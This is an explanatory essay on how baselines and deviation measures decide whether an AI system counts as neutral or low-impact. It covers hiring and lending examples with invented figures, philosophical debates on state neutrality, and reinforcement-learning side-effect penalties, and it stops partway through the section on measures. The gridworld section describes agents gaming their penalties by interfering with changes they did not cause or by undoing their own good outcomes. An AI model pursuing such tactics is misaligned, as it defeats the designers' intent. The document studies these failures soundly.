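# Distributional Neutrality and the Choice of Baseline in Rules on AI Impact

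## What an impact rule has to specify before "no change" means anything

An impact rule limits how far an artificial intelligence (AI) system may change the world around it. Designers, regulators and customers might require a household robot to fetch a box without breaking the vase in its path, a loan-scoring program not to favour one group of applicants over another, or a chatbot that answers questions about an election not to tilt its users' opinions. To apply any of these rules, someone has to compare the state of affairs with the system in place to another state of affairs and judge whether the two are close enough. The second state of affairs is the baseline, which counts as "no change" under the rule.

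Many impact rules concern distributions, meaning how an outcome (jobs, loans, opinions, depictions) is spread over people, groups or cases. A system has distributional neutrality when it leaves a named distribution equal to its baseline. The claim that a system is neutral is therefore incomplete without a named distribution and a baseline.

The problem arose separately in three fields. Researchers who train agents by reward met it when writing side-effect penalties, which deduct points for whatever an agent disturbs during its task. Statisticians and lawyers met it in fairness criteria, the formulas for deciding whether a lending, hiring or bail tool treats groups fairly. People who build and study chatbots met it in political neutrality, which *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines as not favouring some political viewpoints over others.

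*Generative Baseline Hell and the Regulation of Machine-Learning Foundation Models* (Grimmelmann, Reid and Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that an accusation of bias is coherent only if there is a baseline from which to measure the departure. The paper compares this with negligence law, where finding a breach generally means finding that the defendant could and should have done something else. Where nobody can point to an obvious entitlement of that kind, the parties are in what the legal scholar Rick Hills called "baseline hell". Network neutrality escapes this problem, at least in theory, because the internet's own design suggests a baseline in which routers pass on every packet of data without regard to its content or application. A search engine has no such baseline, since its job is to put some pages ahead of others. The paper concludes that a workable baseline is easier to find the more specific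 the application. That seems right, but finding one can still be hard. A hiring tool is about as specific as applications get, and it has at least four plausible baselines.

### One result and four shifts

The running example and its figures are invented. A company begins to use a tool that ranks job applicants. In the tool's first year, 27% of the company's hires are women, up from 20% the year before. The personnel department had forecast 24% for that year without the tool, because more women were entering the trade. Women make up 30% of the qualified applicants and 50% of the working-age population.

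| Baseline | Women's share at the baseline | Shift in percentage points | Shift relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's hires | 20% | +7 | +35% |
| Forecast without the tool | 24% | +3 | +12.5% |
| Qualified applicants | 30% | −3 | −10% |
| Working-age population | 50% | −23 | −46% |

The tool and its result are the same in every row, but the sign changes between the second row and the third, and so does the group with a complaint. Men have lost ground compared with last year or the forecast, while women fall short of their share of the applicants or the population.

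The four baselines answer different questions, and none is a mistake. Last year's figure is a starting-state baseline, which describes the world when the company switched the tool on. The forecast is an inaction baseline, which describes the world as it would be now if the tool had done nothing since. The two differ by four points that would have come anyway, so a company that reports a shift of +7 is crediting the tool with a change in the labour market. The applicant and population shares instead describe the people the company could have hired or, more loosely, the people among whom it operates. Using either as the baseline assumes that hires ought to resemble that pool, whatever the company did in the past.

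### The five parts of a rule

The bare form of an impact rule fits on one line. Let *p* be the distribution with the system in place, *b* the baseline, *d* the deviation measure (the formula that says how far a result lies from the baseline) and *t* the tolerated deviation. The system complies when

*d*(*p*, *b*) ≤ *t*.

An impact rule must specify *b*, *d* and *t*. Because *p* and *b* are distributions, it must also specify the quantity being distributed and the people or cases over which it is spread. Changing any one of these five choices can reverse the verdict.

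An impact rule has to specify which quantity should not change. The company could count hires, but it could also count interviews, starting salaries or people still in post after a year. The same choice arises in political philosophy, in the long argument over whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, meaning their religions and their ideas of how to live. One version of neutrality requires that policy not make one conception more successful than its rivals. Patten points out in *Liberal Neutrality* that "success" can mean popularity, the number of people who hold the conception, or realizability, the ease with which they can live by it. One can rise while the other falls, and the same is true of measures of hiring. If the number of women who apply doubles and the number hired rises by half, the company hires more women, but each female applicant's chance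 of being hired falls by a quarter.

It matters just as much which people or cases the rule covers. Suppose the company hires 200 people a year, half for office posts and half for technical ones. Last year it hired 40 women, 28 for office posts and 12 for technical posts. This year it hired 54, with 44 for office posts and 10 for technical posts. A rule about the whole company would show women's share of hires rising from 20% to 27%, while a rule about technical posts would show it falling from 12% to 10%. The rule also has to specify which sides are entitled to neutrality. Patten calls this the domain of neutrality, and excludes from it conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's freedom to pursue their own. A rule for political answers has to set a similar boundary around the viewpoints that count.

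A usable rule gives the source and date of its baseline figure and the definition behind it. A name such as "last year" or "qualified applicants" is not enough. Last year may have been unusual, and the company using the tool partly decides who counts as qualified. If it drops a degree requirement, the baseline changes even if the tool doesn't.

The deviation measure is the part people most often mistake for a technicality. The result differs from both the forecast and the applicant pool by three percentage points. In relative terms, it differs from the forecast by 12.5% and from the applicant pool by 10%, so under a 10% limit the tool fails against the forecast and just passes against the applicant pool. Relative measures also depend on whose share is used. The forecast implied that 76% of hires would be men, and 73% were, so the same three-point gap is 12.5% of the women's forecast share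 but only about 4% of the men's. A rule may also restrict changes in either direction or in only one. If it forbids only a fall in the women's share, a rise of 7 points is not a breach.

Finally, the rule must specify how much deviation it tolerates. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the tool passes against the forecast and the applicants but fails against last year and the population. With a tolerance of zero, it fails against every baseline, as almost any tool would. If each of 200 hires had a 24% chance of being a woman, the share of women would vary by chance from year to year with a standard deviation of about three points, so the whole +3 shift could be noise. Fisher and colleagues similarly note that because a language model's output is probabilistic, a model that is neutral on average can be biased in a particular answer. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that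 neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

An impact rule must also specify what its limit is for. Patten treats neutrality as a *pro tanto* reason, which has real weight but can be outweighed, whereas many critics had attacked it as a flat prohibition. If the hiring tool's five-point limit worked as a *pro tanto* reason, the company would have to justify the tool's impact once it reached five points. If the limit were a flat prohibition, the company would have to withdraw or change the tool.

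### Aim, treatment and effect

A company might object to being judged by results, because it did not intend to favour anybody and ran every application through the same program. This objection relies on a distinction that John Rawls drew in *Political Liberalism* (1993) between neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect. Rawls was writing about the state and its citizens' "comprehensive doctrines", their general views about life and about right and wrong. Neutrality of aim, in the passage that Fisher and colleagues quote, means that the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one such doctrine over another. Neutrality of effect concerns how the state's actions affect the doctrines, and Rawls thought it could not be achieved.

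Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, gives the reasoning in its usual form. Liberal freedoms and opportunities often lead people to question or abandon their religion, whatever the legislators had in mind. No feasible set of laws would avoid influences of that sort, but legislators can refrain from designing laws to burden a religion, and so neutrality of aim survives. (Whether the same holds for a deployed AI system is a separate argument.)

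Patten finds room for a third kind. He splits policy-making into three parts: the intentions behind a policy (*I*), the policy itself (*P*) and its expected effects (*E*). Neutrality of aim is about *I* and neutrality of effect about *E*, while neutrality of treatment is about *P*. For software, *I* is the reason the company bought the tool, *P* is the scoring procedure and *E* is who gets the jobs. The three can then be defined for any system:

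- Neutrality of aim: not intending to favour any side.
- Neutrality of treatment: applying the same procedure to every side.
- Neutrality of effect: leaving every side no better or worse placed than at the baseline.

Rawls also had a procedural notion of neutrality. Rudisill, in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, explains it as a procedure whose justification appeals to no values at all, or only to values that everyone affected shares. This differs from neutrality of treatment because it is a condition on the reasons behind a procedure, not on how the procedure treats each side.

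Three cases show that a policy can be neutral in its aim, its treatment or its effect without being neutral in all three. Suppose legislators establish a church only because they expect a link with the majority religion to make citizens readier to accept the state's authority. They have no opinion on whether the church's teaching is true. Patten argues that their aim is neutral, but the state plainly treats one religion better than the rest. In the second case, a state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25%, and nobody changes allegiance. The treatment is unequal, but the effect is nil if measured by the number of followers. In the third case, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Many people want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket. Both groups have the same right to sign up, but the cricketers never have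 enough players for a game, so the treatment is equal but the softball players get almost all the benefit.

The same gap has mattered in real disputes. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a state had refused unemployment benefits to Native Americans who lost their jobs for using peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, in religious rituals. The United States Supreme Court upheld the refusal on the ground that the drug laws were neutral in aim. Freeman objects that the majority never considered whether enforcing those laws against rituals served any compelling purpose, and holds more generally that neutral aims don't settle whether people who carry exceptional burdens have been treated fairly.

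The company in the hiring example can therefore be neutral in aim and in treatment under any of the four shifts in the table, because it bought the tool to save its recruiters' time and scores everybody with one formula. Neither kind of neutrality requires a baseline, but neutrality of effect does. Patten defines it by a policy's effects "relative to an appropriate baseline", and the definition does not settle which baseline is appropriate.

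Neutral treatment may need a baseline too, so it is not clearly the safer option. Whether a procedure is the same for everyone depends on how one describes it. If a town builds a lacrosse ground at public expense and lets anyone use it, the rule is the same for every resident, but Patten still counts the policy as a departure from neutral treatment because it supports one activity and not others. Similarly, a scoring formula that deducts points for career breaks applies to every applicant but disadvantages those who have taken them. Judging whether that is equal treatment requires a measure of what the procedure gives each side that does not simply reduce to counting the hires. Patten acknowledges this need, and gives the example of a philanthropist who can give two projects equal money or whatever sums would make them equally successful. The measure of input is obvious when the input is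 money, but much less obvious for a scoring formula.

Testing for aim has a different weakness, because outsiders can seldom check what the aim was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that officials' aims "are not always open to view". Officials may also have several motives at once. For these reasons, some supporters of state neutrality test the justifications that officials give in public instead of their aims. A regulator could likewise ask the company for its reasons, but those would not show how the tool affected anyone's chances.

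Philosophers who defend state neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to put it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, which also cites Steven Wall, who thinks they do so too hastily. Patten puts it aside because almost no policy would satisfy it, since even the basic liberties make dull and unpopular ways of life harder to sustain. Someone writing an impact rule cannot put effect aside so readily, because a ban on side effects is a ban on certain results. But Patten's objection applies most strongly to a rule that covers every way of life and tolerates no deviation. A rule that specifies one distribution, one baseline and a margin of five points is much easier to satisfy, and the hiring tool satisfies it when measured against the forecast.

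## Can a deployed system leave every distribution as it was?

Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality in AI is impossible, both in theory and in practice. If the same were true of distributions in general, no system could satisfy any impact rule. But people who call neutrality impossible are making several claims, which differ greatly in strength. Some can be proved in a few lines, some hold only in certain circumstances, and some are true by definition but don't rule out anything that people wanted.

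### Two baselines, one result

No result can match two different baselines. If one baseline defines "no change" as 20% and another as 24%, the hiring tool cannot satisfy both, because women's share of this year's hires is a single number. This is trivial, and it is more useful to know how close one result can come to both baselines. A short derivation, original to this reference, gives the answer.

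Let *p* be the result and let *a* and *b* be two baselines. Suppose that the deviation measure *d* behaves like ordinary distance. It is zero only between identical distributions, it is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The condition about detours is the triangle inequality:

*d*(*p*, *a*) + *d*(*p*, *b*) ≥ *d*(*a*, *b*).

Whenever the baselines differ, the right-hand side is greater than zero, so the two deviations cannot both be zero. At least one must be half of *d*(*a*, *b*) or more. Last year's 20% and the forecast of 24% are four points apart, so the two deviations add up to at least four points, and at least one is two points or more. A result of 22% would differ from each baseline by two points. The tool's actual result, 27%, differs from last year's figure by seven points and from the forecast by three.

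A result can satisfy two baselines at once only if the rule's tolerance is at least half the distance between them. With a tolerance of five points, any share from 19% to 25% would comply with a rule that used both last year's figure and the forecast. If the rule also used the applicant pool's 30%, only a share of 25% would comply, or exactly 50 women among 200 hires. If it used the working-age population's 50% as well, no result would comply unless the tolerance were at least 15 points.

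These figures depend on the deviation measure. If the company squared the gaps, a result of 22% would score 2² = 4 against each baseline, for a total of 8, while the baselines would be 4² = 16 apart, so the triangle inequality would fail. Relative deviations differ by direction, since 24% is a fifth more than 20% but 20% is a sixth less than 24%. Under either measure, a result still cannot score zero against both baselines, but half the distance between them is no longer the right tolerance.

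This applies even to a tool that the company bought and never switched on. If the forecast was right, women's share would rise to 24% anyway, so the idle tool would match the inaction baseline but miss the starting-state baseline by four points. The impossibility theorems about fair scoring are similar in that they show that certain equalities cannot all hold when groups have different base rates, except in special cases.

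### One share fixed, others free to move

A system can still match one baseline exactly, but doing so may guarantee little. In an invented example, a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and half the applicants in each group have low incomes. Before it uses a scoring tool, the lender approves 50 people in each group, 25 with low incomes and 25 with high incomes. A regulator tells it to keep each group's approval rate where it was. With the tool, the lender still approves 50 people in each group, but 20 of the approvals in each group that went to low-income applicants now go to high-income ones.

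| Applicants | Approved before | Approved with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Group B | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Low income, both groups | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| High income, both groups | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

The lender has complied to the letter, and a low-income applicant's chance of a loan has dropped from 50% to 10%.

A second rule, about income, would not solve the problem. The lender could approve 5 low-income and 45 high-income applicants in group A, and 45 low-income and 5 high-income applicants in group B. Each group and each income band would still have 50 approvals, but approvals for low-income applicants in group A would have fallen from 25 to 5. Even if the regulator fixed the number for every combination of group and income, the lender's choices could still shift loans between young and old, or between town and country.

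Taking this reasoning to its limit gives a short proof, which again has no published source. A category can contain a single person. If someone who would have got a loan at the baseline is refused one, the approval rate in the category that contains only her falls from 100% to 0%. Taken literally, then, a demand to leave every distribution over every possible category unchanged is a demand to leave each person's outcome unchanged. Hardly anyone means that by a ban on side effects, so a rule has to name the distributions it protects.

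Philosophers have argued over a similar restriction. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) describes the distinction between comprehensive and narrow neutrality in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Comprehensive neutrality means helping or hindering two parties equally in everything relevant to their conflict. Narrow neutrality requires this only for things the parties would not want if they had no conflict. A country that keeps supplying food to one side in a war can be narrowly neutral, but one that supplies weapons to that side cannot.

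Raz thought that the conflict between conceptions of the good was comprehensive, because people pursue a good life with everything they have. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that such conflicts can be divided into narrower ones. A man whom an atheist state prevents from becoming a priest is unlikely to be satisfied with better opportunities in sport, so neutrality towards him concerns the particular resources and protections he needs to become one. Iwasa objects that letting him become a priest is not neutral towards people who want an atheist community, since the two arrangements cannot coexist. This objection shows that a narrow rule can leave some people worse off, but not that the rule is impossible to follow. Sadurski's point applies well to the lender, since better savings accounts would not make up for the loans that low-income applicants no longer get.

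### Whether a useful system has to shift something

Whether a system must shift some distribution to be useful enough to pay for depends on what "distribution" and "useful" mean. A distribution can show who has what, or only how many people have how much. If two people trade places, only the first kind of distribution changes.

Suppose a hospital ward has 20 nurses, ten on day shifts and ten on night shifts. Four of the day nurses would rather work nights, and four of the night nurses would rather work days. A scheduling program swaps those eight nurses' shifts. The ward still has ten nurses on each shift, so the program has made eight people better off without changing the overall distribution of shifts.

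However, another distribution has changed, because the number of nurses who have the shift they want has risen from 12 to 20. If "useful" means that a system raises the total amount of some good, a useful system must change the distribution of that good, because two identical distributions have the same total. This proves the claim only for that good, which may not be the one the rule protects.

If "useful" means only that the buyer gains, a system can be useful without changing the distribution of wealth. Suppose a trading program wins £1,000 for an investor who has £5,000, at the expense of one who has £6,000. The two investors swap places, but one still has £6,000 and the other £5,000.

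Whether a useful hiring tool shifts the distribution of jobs is therefore contingent. A tool could save recruiters a week's work while reproducing their choices exactly, which would change their hours but not who is hired. Patten's view that almost no policy is neutral in effect is also contingent, because it generalises about how laws affect ways of life. Under his definition, a state that makes one conception of the good more successful can still be neutral in effect if other policies make the rivals more successful to the same degree, a possibility that critics of neutrality seldom mention.

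### Inaction and the stronger side

Fisher and colleagues argue that a party cannot become neutral by doing nothing, because taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. They cite Iwasa's paper and mention wars in which a neutral stance benefits the stronger nation. The philosopher Alan Montefiore gives the classic illustration. Two children in a dispute each ask their father to take their side. The older and stronger child will win whether the father refuses to intervene or helps both equally.

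Raz drew a more limited lesson from this story than Fisher and colleagues do from the general point. According to Iwasa, Raz used it to show that neutrality and fairness differ, since the father can be neutral and still treat the weaker child unfairly. Sofianopoulos (1995) argues in *Three Views of Political Philosophizing and the Idea of State Neutrality* that the father's conduct violates our idea of parenthood, not our idea of neutrality. Hardly anyone expects a neutral country to help the weaker side in a war until the odds are even, although Sofianopoulos adds that some people were asking the United Nations to do roughly that in the Yugoslav wars of the time.

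A father who does nothing has, by definition, no effect relative to the inaction baseline. He favours the older child only relative to a baseline that gives both children an equal chance. No conduct can match both baselines because they differ, so the argument is another application of the triangle inequality rather than a separate impossibility.

Inaction favours a stronger side only if one side is stronger and the bystander could have made a difference. Sofianopoulos remarks that Ireland was too far from Peru and Ecuador, and had too few links with them, to be called "neutral" in their conflict. A widely used chatbot is seldom so remote. If it declines to discuss a local election, a well-known incumbent keeps any advantage that comes from voters not knowing the challenger.

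Raz's example, which Iwasa quotes, concerns Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no relations with either country. Suppose it could have sold both a commodity that was useful to both but scarce in only one. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay had to start supplying the country with the shortage to be neutral. Yet on the ordinary understanding, it would have broken its neutrality by starting to supply militarily useful goods after the fighting began.

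Sadurski answered that each side goes to war with rational expectations about its allies and suppliers, and that a third party hinders nobody by behaving as expected. Iwasa replies that rational expectations vary with people's assumptions, even in the same circumstances. Both have a point. Sadurski is proposing a baseline, much like the personnel department's forecast. Two competent forecasters could put women's expected share of hires at 23% and 25%, so the baseline would be uncertain by a point or two but still meaningful.

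A more sweeping argument in the passages that Iwasa quotes is that whether someone acts neutrally depends on the baseline, that different baselines always give conflicting judgments, and that there are "no rational grounds to prefer one to the others". Iwasa attributes the argument to Raz, though in the quoted words Raz could be describing a case that other people make. Neutrality does depend on the baseline, but different baselines do not always conflict, since the hiring tool passes a five-point test against both the forecast and the applicant pool.

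Only the claim about rational grounds would be seriously damaging, and nobody has proved it. If the company wants to know what the tool caused, the forecast is a better baseline than last year's figure. We can therefore rank a rule's possible baselines by how well they serve its purpose.

Writers on the state's treatment of religion have reached the same view. Sadurski (1990), in *Neutrality of Law Towards Religion*, notes that the meaning of "neutrality" does not settle whether a state should help no religion or help all of them equally. People who argue about which policy is neutral usually understand the word but disagree about why the state should be neutral. The reference entry *Neutrality, Political* likewise treats the choice between neutral reasons and equal impact as one that must reflect the deeper values behind the principle.

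### The midpoint as a position

Fisher and colleagues also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are themselves a political position. This is true almost by definition, so a chatbot that always gives the moderate answer favours moderates. But it does not follow that every answer favours somebody, because a chatbot can describe several positions without adopting any. Fisher and colleagues propose this as one of eight techniques for approximating neutrality.

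Iwasa illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose that people want different amounts of one good, and that too much is as unwelcome as too little. If one person wants −4 units and another wants 6, a state that supplies 1 is five units away from what each wants. If a third person wants 1, supplying 1 favours that person, and no other amount is equally far from what all three want. Iwasa concludes that in a real population the possibility of a neutral amount is "almost zero".

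One can prove the stronger result that no point on a line is equally far from three different positions on it. The only point equally far from two of them is their midpoint, and a third position at the same distance from that midpoint would have to coincide with one of the first two. The result depends on having only one dimension. If three people disagree about two issues and their positions do not fall on one straight line, there is always a point equally far from all three, though it may be far from anything they want.

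The proof applies to a state that must supply everyone with the same amount and that counts as neutral only if this amount is equally far from what each person wants. A rule that compares the supply this year with the supply last year does not require such an amount. A system that serves people one at a time and can give them different amounts does not require one either.

Iwasa adds that the state could approximate neutrality by supplying an absurd amount that nobody wants, such as 1,000 units. The three people would then be 1,004, 994 and 999 units from their wishes. Those distances are nearly equal as ratios, but the largest exceeds the smallest by 10 units, compared with 5 when the supply is 1. Whether this comes closer to neutrality therefore depends on how deviation is measured.

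### Neutrality by degrees

The usual reply to all these arguments is that a system can be more or less neutral even if it can never be perfectly neutral. Fisher and colleagues take this from Raz, who wrote that "one can deviate from complete neutrality to a greater or lesser extent". Iwasa draws on the same book but attributes the opposite view to Raz, that a state can neither achieve nor approximate neutrality.

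Smith (1998) explains in *As Square a Circle as Possible* why aiming for as much neutrality as possible might not help. A student who cannot draw a perfectly straight line can sensibly be told to draw one as straight as possible, but it makes no sense to ask for as square a circle as possible. Smith believes that neutrality towards all religious and secular beliefs is impossible in the same way as a square circle, because any account of how the state should treat religion has to rest on some of those beliefs.

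Degrees of neutrality make sense only once someone has fixed a baseline and a deviation measure. If women's share of hires fell from 27% to 25%, it would move closer to last year's figure and to the forecast, but further from women's share of the applicant pool and of the population. Without a chosen baseline, nobody could say whether 25% is more neutral. Measured against the forecast, it is, because the deviation shrinks from three points to one.

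Matching both 20% and 24% at once is a contradictory demand, like Smith's square circle, but it still has a best compromise if someone decides how to weigh the two misses. Aiming for 22% keeps the larger miss as small as possible, while any target from 20% to 24% minimizes the sum of the misses. Smith's analogy is therefore an objection to seeking neutrality without choosing a baseline, but not to a rule that has one.

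Smith's other objection is harder to answer. He imagines a society, much like colonial America, in which nearly everyone is some kind of Protestant. A measure that benefited all Protestant denominations might seem neutral to Protestants, because they would compare only those denominations and overlook Catholics, Jews and Muslims. Leaving people out of the comparison can therefore make a measure seem more neutral. The lender in the loan example could create the same impression by publishing its approval rates by group but omitting income.

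In an argument close to Smith's square circle, Fisher and colleagues say that the concept of political neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility. Iwasa similarly follows the legal scholar Michael Perry in holding that neutral politics has no neutral justification. Patten accepts this but denies that it matters. He treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, meaning that people adopt it for reasons that need not be neutral. If the United States stayed out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden, it would still be neutral in that dispute. The claim that neutrality rests on values is therefore true, but it does not undermine an impact rule. A regulator who limits a tool's effect on women's hiring does so for a reason, and having a reason does not make the limit unattainable.

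### When neutral aims or treatment are enough

Some defenders of neutrality don't ask for equal results. Sofianopoulos observes that people who call state neutrality impracticable tend to assume it means neutrality of outcome, which would require the state to keep the number of followers of each way of life fixed. Bruce Ackerman, a legal theorist who defends state neutrality, replies that neutrality was never "a way of directly assessing consequences". A football referee who penalises one team may cause it to lose, but he remains neutral if he applies the rules.

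Fisher and colleagues object that neutrality cannot be established on either reading, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hard to discern. The political philosopher Susan Mendus, whom Sofianopoulos quotes, adds that a claim of neutral motives may be a "fig leaf" for hostility to some group, and that a way of life can die out because of consequences that legislators foresaw but did not intend.

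These objections are about checking whether a system is neutral, and a system can be neutral even if nobody can confirm it. Measurement after deployment can reduce uncertainty about effects, but uncertainty about motives is harder to reduce. Rawls and the philosopher Brian Barry limit the problem by requiring neutral aims of a society's constitutional principles but not of every statute, since a decision to fund a museum or preserve a wilderness is bound to promote somebody's idea of the good.

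Courts have also combined the tests. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the United States Supreme Court required government action to have a secular purpose and a primary effect that neither advanced nor inhibited religion, and to avoid excessive entanglement with religion. Sadurski points out that the purpose requirement was yes-or-no, while "excessive" clearly allowed for degrees and "primary" arguably did. The Court admitted that identifying a law's primary effect called for "metaphysical judgments", and it has since abandoned the test.

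Whether neutral aims or neutral treatment are enough depends on what a rule is meant to protect. The lender could have installed its tool only to reduce defaults and scored everyone with the same formula while low-income approvals fell from 50 to 10. It would not have broken a rule against favouritism or against using different formulas for different people. If the regulator wants low-income applicants to keep getting loans, it needs a rule about their approvals, which the lender could meet by approving 50 of them, as before.

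## Choosing a baseline for an agent that acts: starting state, inaction or the last step

A regulator can count a lender's approvals once a year and compare the count with a fixed number. An agent that acts step by step, such as a robot fetching a box, is harder to compare with a baseline. Each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next, and the people and machines around it change that situation too. Whoever sets the baseline has to decide at which moment the imagined world without the agent's action diverges from the real one.

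Between 2018 and 2020, researchers studied these baselines in gridworlds, simulated rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most points. A designer who gives an agent points for delivering a box can easily forget to deduct points for breaking a vase, and the agent will then break the vase if that saves a step.

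### The penalty and its three baselines

A team at DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied penalties of a general form. At each step the agent earns

*r*(*s*, *a*) − β · *d*(*s′*, *b*),

where *r* is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, *s′* is the state that results, *b* is the baseline state and *d* is the deviation measure. The number β sets how many points each unit of deviation costs.

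The alternative to a penalty is a constraint, such as a ban on anything the agent cannot undo. An agent under that ban could never make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. Under a penalty, a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. In Patten's terms, the penalty works like a *pro tanto* reason and the constraint like a flat prohibition.

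To define the baselines, let *s*ₙ be the state after *n* steps, and let *I*(*s*) be the state that follows *s* if the agent does nothing for one step. In a world without chance, the three baselines after *n* steps are:

- Starting-state baseline: *b* = *s*₀, the world at the moment when someone switched the agent on.
- Inaction baseline: *b* = *I*ⁿ(*s*₀), the world after *n* steps in which the agent did nothing at all.
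- Stepwise inaction baseline: *b* = *I*(*s*ₙ₋₁), the world if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Doing nothing here means taking a "no-op", an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. (Armstrong and Levinstein had earlier proposed comparing with a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on, and neither definition suits every setting.)

In the hiring example, a stepwise baseline would be the women's share if the company had made its latest appointment without the tool and all earlier ones as it actually did.

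### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi to show a problem with the starting-state baseline. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by walking to a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Nobody can restore an eaten dish, so the meal counts as a deviation from the starting state even though the agent had no part in it. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by knocking the sushi off the belt before the human eats it. This is interference, where an agent stays near the baseline by stopping changes it did not cause.

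Similarly, a hiring tool trained to stay near last year's 20% could score better by turning away the additional women entering the trade.

The inaction baseline removes this problem, since the human eats the sushi in the imagined world too. But it creates another, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own effects, including good ones, to return to the baseline. The researchers illustrated this with a gridworld called Vase. A vase travels along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns its reward by lifting it off. The vase breaks in the imagined world where the agent did nothing, so the agent is penalized for the deviation while the rescued vase stays intact. It can end the penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

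An invented case with simpler rules quantifies both problems. An episode lasts ten steps. A vase on a belt will break at step 4 unless the agent lifts it off, which earns 1 point the first time. If the agent later puts it back, the vase breaks at step 6. The deviation is 1 when the vase is intact in one of the two worlds being compared and broken in the other, and 0 otherwise. β is 0.2. Under the starting-state and inaction baselines, the agent loses 0.2 on every step with a deviation. Under the stepwise baseline, it loses 0.2 once for each action that changes whether the vase will survive.

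| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase and leaves it safe | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under the inaction baseline, a vase that stays safe differs from the broken one on all seven steps from 4 to 10, so the score is 1 − 7 × 0.2 = −0.4, which is worse than doing nothing. A vase that is rescued but breaks at step 6 differs only on steps 4 and 5, so the score is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. A smaller penalty per step, β, could make a lasting rescue score better than no rescue, but it would still score worse than a temporary one, because 1 − 7β is less than 1 − 2β for every positive β.

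The stepwise baseline reverses the order. Lifting the vase off the belt incurs a penalty of 0.2, because the vase would have broken if the agent had skipped that action. Once the vase is off the belt, its safety is part of the baseline and adds no further penalty. Putting it back changes what will happen to it again, which adds another 0.2.

The starting-state baseline also ranks the plans correctly, but only because the designer wants the vase to stay as it was. Suppose the vase's owner wants to smash it and the agent gets no reward for saving it. Under the starting-state baseline, doing nothing still scores −1.4, while lifting the vase off and keeping it scores 0, so the agent scores 1.4 points more by interfering. Under either inaction baseline, doing nothing scores 0 and every other plan scores less.

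*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and explained what each baseline assumes. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world is already arranged to suit the designer's real goals. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes under way when the agent starts suit those goals. The stepwise baseline assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people do when they work around a robot. All three are assumptions about whose arrangements deserve protection, and none follows from the idea of a side effect.

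### Measuring the deviation

A deviation of 0 or 1 is enough for one vase but not for a whole room. The oldest general measure is unreachability, which is based on how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. In a world without chance it equals γᴺ, where *N* is the smallest number of steps from *x* to *y* and the discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Unreachability is then

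*d*(*s*, *b*) = 1 − *R*(*s*, *b*).

When γ = 1, the measure penalizes only changes the agent can't undo. A smaller γ adds a penalty for reversible changes, because undoing them takes time.

The weakness of unreachability is that it has a maximum value. After any irreversible action, the agent can't reach the baseline, so the deviation is 1, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in Box, a gridworld from a 2017 suite that most of them had helped design. A box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes it down into a corner, where it can't be moved again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it to the right, where it can still be moved. Even on the longer route, the agent can push the box back only by ending up on the other side of it, so the exact starting state is unreachable either way. Both routes therefore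 get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

Their alternative, relative reachability, asks how many states the agent has put out of reach, compared with the baseline:

*d*(*s*, *b*) = the average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0).

A room with two vases has four possible states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, or both broken. The agent can reach all four from the state with both intact. With γ = 1, if it breaks one vase, it can reach only two of the four states, so the deviation is 0.5. If it breaks both, it loses three states and the deviation is 0.75. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases.

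Relative reachability is not an ordinary distance because it counts only losses. A room with two intact vases scores 0 both against a baseline of two intact vases and against a baseline in which one is broken. The earlier proof that no result can match two different baselines requires that only identical states score 0, so it does not cover such measures. A rule that forbids only losses is easier to satisfy under several baselines at once.

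Turner and colleagues generalised the idea from reaching states to earning rewards. Their measure, attainable utility, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are extra scoring rules that have nothing to do with the task. If *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from state *s* under rule *i*, then

*d*(*s*, *b*) = the average over all rules *i* of |*V*ᵢ(*b*) − *V*ᵢ(*s*)|.

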